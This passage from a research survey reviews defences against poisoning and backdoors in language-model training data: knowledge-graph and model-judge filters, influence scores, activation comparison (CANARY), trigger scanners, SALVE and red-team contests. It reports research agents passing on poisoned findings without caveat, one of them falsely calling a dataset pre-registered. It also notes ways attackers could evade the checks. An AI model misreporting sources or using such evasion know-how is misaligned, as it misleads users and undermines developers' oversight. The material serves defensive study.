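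The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was wrong. Alber and colleagues used the graph to check the models' answers, but checking the training documents would be harder. If half the content in their test was harmful, the graph wrongly flagged about 23% of the rest. At that rate, a developer would lose nearly a quarter of the unpoisoned medical text to remove a tiny amount of poison. According to Alber and colleagues' supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from the PubMed collections of articles and abstracts, so much of the loss would probably be research. A graph is also least likely to contain new findings.

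Another objection, from Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) in *Distributed Denial of Science*, is that people build knowledge graphs from published literature, so an attacker who plants enough false papers could corrupt the graph too. Medicine is also an unusually favourable subject, because experts maintain large collections of its basic facts, while obscure subjects are unlikely to have them.

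### A language model as judge

A language model can check many more kinds of claim than a graph can, and it can also detect text that is slanted or out of place. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues compared a language-model judge with two statistical filters in *Insider Training* (2025). They did this work at LASR Labs, a London research programme, before *Phantom Transfer*.

The attacker in their experiments is an insider at an AI company who wants a model to favour turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom. Officially, the training is meant to make the model's answers shorter. One attack resembles *Phantom Transfer* and trains on 10,000 short answers from a model with a hidden preference for the target. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The grader secretly rewards praise of the target,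 and the attacker adds prompts where mentioning the target makes sense.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, was told the official purpose but not the target or the method of attack. It first read all the examples together and listed suspicious themes, then checked each example against the list. One statistical filter compared word frequencies with those in clean data. The other filter removed examples whose embeddings were closer to the rest of the suspect data than to clean data. The table shows the share of poison that each filter caught and, in brackets, the share of clean examples it flagged. The two sets of answers had no clean examples.

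| Filter | Answers, turkeys | Answers, UK | Prompts, turkeys | Prompts, UK, handwritten | Prompts, UK, from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Embeddings | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |

The judge did no better than random removal on the short answers. This result fits the later failure of model judges on *Phantom Transfer*. The prompts about turkeys were the easiest to catch, probably because turkeys are a rare subject. They appear in 0.1% of the public dataset that supplied the clean prompts, while the UK appears in 2.2%.

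The statistical filters' low false-positive rates depended on having clean data of the same kind. Draganov and colleagues also ran both filters on a clean set of harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, the embedding filter flagged 13.6% of these requests and the word-frequency filter 77.6%.

Filtering the short answers did not weaken the attack. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the models favoured the target less after filtering, but random removal often had a similar effect. With the handwritten prompts, the model chose the UK over another country 14% of the time after the judge's filtering and 31% after random removal. Chance may explain this difference, because the judge removed only 7% of the poison and the original model chose the UK about 20% of the time. A filter on the prompts also leaves the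 biased grader in place.

Judge models can still find more obvious poison. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a model rate samples of training data. This caught poison that audits of the finished model missed, although the judge gave its highest rating to only three to seven samples per dataset.

### Telling a model to look

The judge's only task in *Insider Training* was to find poison, but a model working on something else may not check for it. Gyevnár and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by giving three AI agents ordinary research questions on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each subject, the researchers altered a copy of a real dataset to support a false conclusion and made the copy appear in the agents' searches without releasing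 it to the public.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of 450 runs, and in nearly half of all runs they reported its false findings without caveat. They flagged a problem in only 27 (7.1%) of the runs in which they downloaded it, and in 23 of those they blamed an honest mistake rather than manipulation. One agent falsely described a poisoned dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its creators had published their plan in advance.

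Gyevnár and colleagues then compared three sets of instructions, with 150 new runs for each.

| Instructions | Flagged the poisoned dataset | Used it in the analysis | Reported false findings, with or without caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question only | 8.0% | 86.0% | 77.3% |
| Act as a rigorous, critical scientist | 30.7% | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| The same, and audit every dataset | 77.3% | 40.0% | 8.7% |

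The agents could recognise most of the poison but rarely looked for it until told to. The original task did not require them to doubt a dataset, and they usually started the analysis if the description was plausible. With the audit, every run that reported the false findings included a caveat. In three runs, the audit also led to wrong advice against using a genuine dataset, because of real oddities in the data.

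Instructions can help only if the data contains clues. The altered datasets contained some, such as impossible values and disagreements with other sources, but a short answer from a model with a hidden pro-British bias may contain none.

In what the researchers call a provenance audit, agents looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked its downloads and ratings, calculated simple statistics, compared it with related datasets, and considered whether someone had manipulated it. Only some of these checks concerned where the data came from. The agents' verdicts depended most on the comparison and the statistics, though these were not necessarily the most accurate checks. Download counts are easy to inflate because three of the four hosting sites in the study count downloads by a dataset's owner. An audit like this takes several searches, so it is practical for a few datasets but not for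 billions of web pages.

### Authors, dates and earlier versions

Records of who wrote each document and when it changed could make the existing filters more sensitive. Take the earlier case of a word that an attacker uses in 1.2% of examples instead of 1.0%. When the attacker had written only a tenth of the 52,000 examples, the excess was about 0.5 standard deviations. If ten contractors wrote equal shares and the company tested each one separately, the dishonest one would stand out by

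$$z = \frac{62.4 - 52}{\sqrt{5{,}200 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}} \approx 1.4.$$

Separating the documents by author makes the signal about three times as strong. It is still too weak to justify accusing anyone, but a somewhat larger difference would be detectable. An attacker who used ten accounts would remove this advantage.

Comparing successive crawls of a page could help in a similar way. In an earlier example, 20 tokens of gibberish raised the perplexity of a 2,000-token page only from 32 to 35. A filter that scored only the text added since the last crawl would give those 20 tokens a perplexity of about 131,000. Comparison would also show when all the content at an old address had changed, as might happen after someone bought a lapsed domain. However, a new page has no earlier version, and legitimate websites change often. Comparison also doesn't show whether a fluent addition is true,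 although it leaves a reviewer much less text to read. Separating comments from the main text, as Graf and colleagues suggest, would have some of the same benefits without requiring an earlier copy.

These examples show what such records would make possible, but they don't give a measured detection rate. Carlini and colleagues came closest to a test by estimating how much vandalism a delay in copying Wikipedia would remove. Their estimate is based on past vandalism, and a careful attacker's edit might last longer. Gyevnár and colleagues also propose that trusted organisations certify datasets as genuine, but they haven't tested this.

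Records are useful against insiders only if the insiders can't change them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. This would make it harder to add documents secretly after the filters had run, and would preserve the data for investigators who later found something wrong with the model. But the records would not identify a poisoned document that had entered through the normal process.

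### Influence scores

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and estimate how much each example affected it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did this for models that summarise documents. The attacker had altered some of the summaries in the fine-tuning data, for instance by making them toxic or changing facts. For each training example $i$, the method estimates

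$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{clean}}^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the model's loss on the example and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is its loss on a clean document and summary. Each gradient, written $\nabla$, shows how the loss changes as the weights change. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and is used to estimate how far the weights would move if the example counted for more. The score is therefore an estimate of how much giving the example slightly more weight would raise or lower the loss on the clean document.

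Thota and Nilizadeh average the scores over 1,000 clean documents and keep the examples with the largest effects in either direction. An unusually helpful clean example can also have a large effect, so they then look for signs of tampering, such as a hostile summary of a favourable article. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly isn't feasible for a language model, but their approximation takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters.

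Across nine models and six datasets, between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how much poison the method missed. Adjusting the weights to make the flagged summaries less likely restored about 85% of the models' original behaviour. Against attackers who knew about the defence, the figure was between 78% and 82%.

The defender needs the fine-tuning data, the model's weights and preferably some clean documents. The main weakness is the assumption that each poisoned example has an unusually strong effect, since hidden-trait poison may instead spread a small effect over thousands of examples. Summaries are also easier to check than most fine-tuning data, because each one comes with the document it is supposed to describe.

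### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A company that receives a fine-tuned model may never see the training data, but if it has the original model, it can look for changes between the two. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the two models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

The method gives both models the same 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring features. It drops the features that mostly reflect writing style and measures the size of what remains. A change much larger than ordinary fine-tuning produces is a sign of poisoning.

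In Parekh's main test, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on harmful medical advice mixed with sound advice. The CANARY detector separated poisoned models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A search of the models' answers found no harmful advice until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless legal text or random tokens did not trigger CANARY.

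The paper's abstract reports this result for four kinds of model at 1% poison, but the paper describes experiments at that dose only on the smallest model. At 5%, the AUROC for a model with 1.7 billion parameters was about 0.82. The separation between clean and poisoned models was nearly as large at 1% as at 20%, though a measure of contamination would be expected to show more separation at the higher dose. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable dose, however, assumes that the score rises in proportion to the dose.

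CANARY was also weaker (AUROC 0.82 to 0.86) when Parekh fine-tuned the small model with a very small LoRA add-on. Parekh argues that such an add-on limits the harm an attacker can do. That isn't a safe assumption for hidden traits, because the number-sequence effect that Nief and colleagues studied depended on LoRA.

To use CANARY, a defender must have the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model and be able to trust the original. CANARY can flag the fine-tuned model but does not identify the documents responsible. Nobody has yet shown that it works on large models; the biggest in Parekh's tests had about 2 billion parameters.

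Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare the outputs of a fine-tuned model and the original, so they don't need the weights. Their method finds the tasks on which the models' predictions differ most, then looks for phrases that the fine-tuned model uses repeatedly and the original never uses. They tested it on 216 poisoned models and report few false positives. The poisoned task has to be on a prepared list of 141 tasks. The method also flags a model only when the same new phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task, so it could miss a bias that the model words differently each time.

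### Recovering a trigger from the model

In February 2026, Microsoft published a way to look for backdoors in a language model without using its training data or an earlier version of the model. The method relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. Microsoft found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned data especially strongly and will reproduce some of it when given only the special markers that normally structure a chat.

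The scanner collects this text, picks out recurring strings, and tests each one in prompts for signs of a trigger. A backdoored model tends to focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its reply becomes almost completely predictable. Partial or altered triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

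The defender needs the model's files to run the scanner, so an outside customer can't use it on a model available only through an online service. The scanner's main weakness is that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, can produce a different program each time. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The defender can add any trigger the scanner does find directly to a keyword filter.

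### Recovering a hidden instruction from the data

A general preference, such as a liking for cats, has no trigger to recover. The method that Hu and colleagues used to recover such preferences from number sequences, SALVE, leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches for the instruction $s$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, s),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt in the dataset, $y_i$ is its answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A lower value means that the instruction makes the answers easier to predict.

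There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so SALVE starts with lists of numbers that replace words in the model's input and that ordinary training methods can adjust gradually. It then prompts the model to put these lists into words. The model generates one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best predict a sample of the data.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods failed in all 20 of their runs, mostly returning gibberish or generic instructions. The average loss was 0.523 with no instruction, 0.410 with the original instruction and 0.437 with SALVE's, so SALVE's instruction reduced the loss by about three quarters as much as the original did.

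SALVE also identified the preference in datasets that barely affected the models trained on them, so a positive result doesn't mean the data would change a particular model. In another test, the researchers selected 25,000 pairs of answers from a real dataset of 740,000 because the pairs together favoured flattery or malice. SALVE usually described the trait in at least one of three attempts, but almost never found one in randomly selected pairs.

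The defender needs the dataset and a model whose weights are available. The main weakness of the evidence is that Hu and colleagues built or selected all the poisoned datasets to carry a trait. In ordinary fine-tuning data, the instruction that fits best might be to answer briefly, and it could hide the effect of a smaller amount of poison. The recovered instructions can also contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery.

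### Experiments with attackers and defenders

Researchers tested most of these checks against attacks fixed in advance, or against only a few attempts to evade them. Forethought proposes repeated contests between a red team, which poisons a model, and a blue team, which tries to stop it. The red team wins if the model passes the blue team's checks and then misbehaves in use.

The blue team starts with the best available filters and model audits and keeps them fixed while the red team tries to evade them. If the red team fails, it gets more power, such as being allowed to add large amounts of poison at any stage, test its attacks repeatedly against the defences, or inspect the model during training. Once an attack succeeds, the red team's method stays fixed while the blue team improves its defences. If the blue team still can't win reliably, it gets extra resources, such as records of where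 the data came from, and the contest starts again.

These contests could show which safeguards are worth their cost. If the blue team wins only when it has a complete record of the training data, companies would have a reason to build a record-keeping system early. They might also learn that they should keep the details of their filters secret. However, a defence could get better at stopping one red team but not others, so Forethought's stated goal is a set of techniques that also works against new attacks.

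Forethought describes the proposal as a rough research note. It is mainly concerned with future models that could secretly serve one person or group. It would put about 40% of new research effort into cases where companies track all their training data and 55% into cases where they audit the finished model without such records. It favors the second case partly because very capable AI might arrive before the tracking systems are ready.
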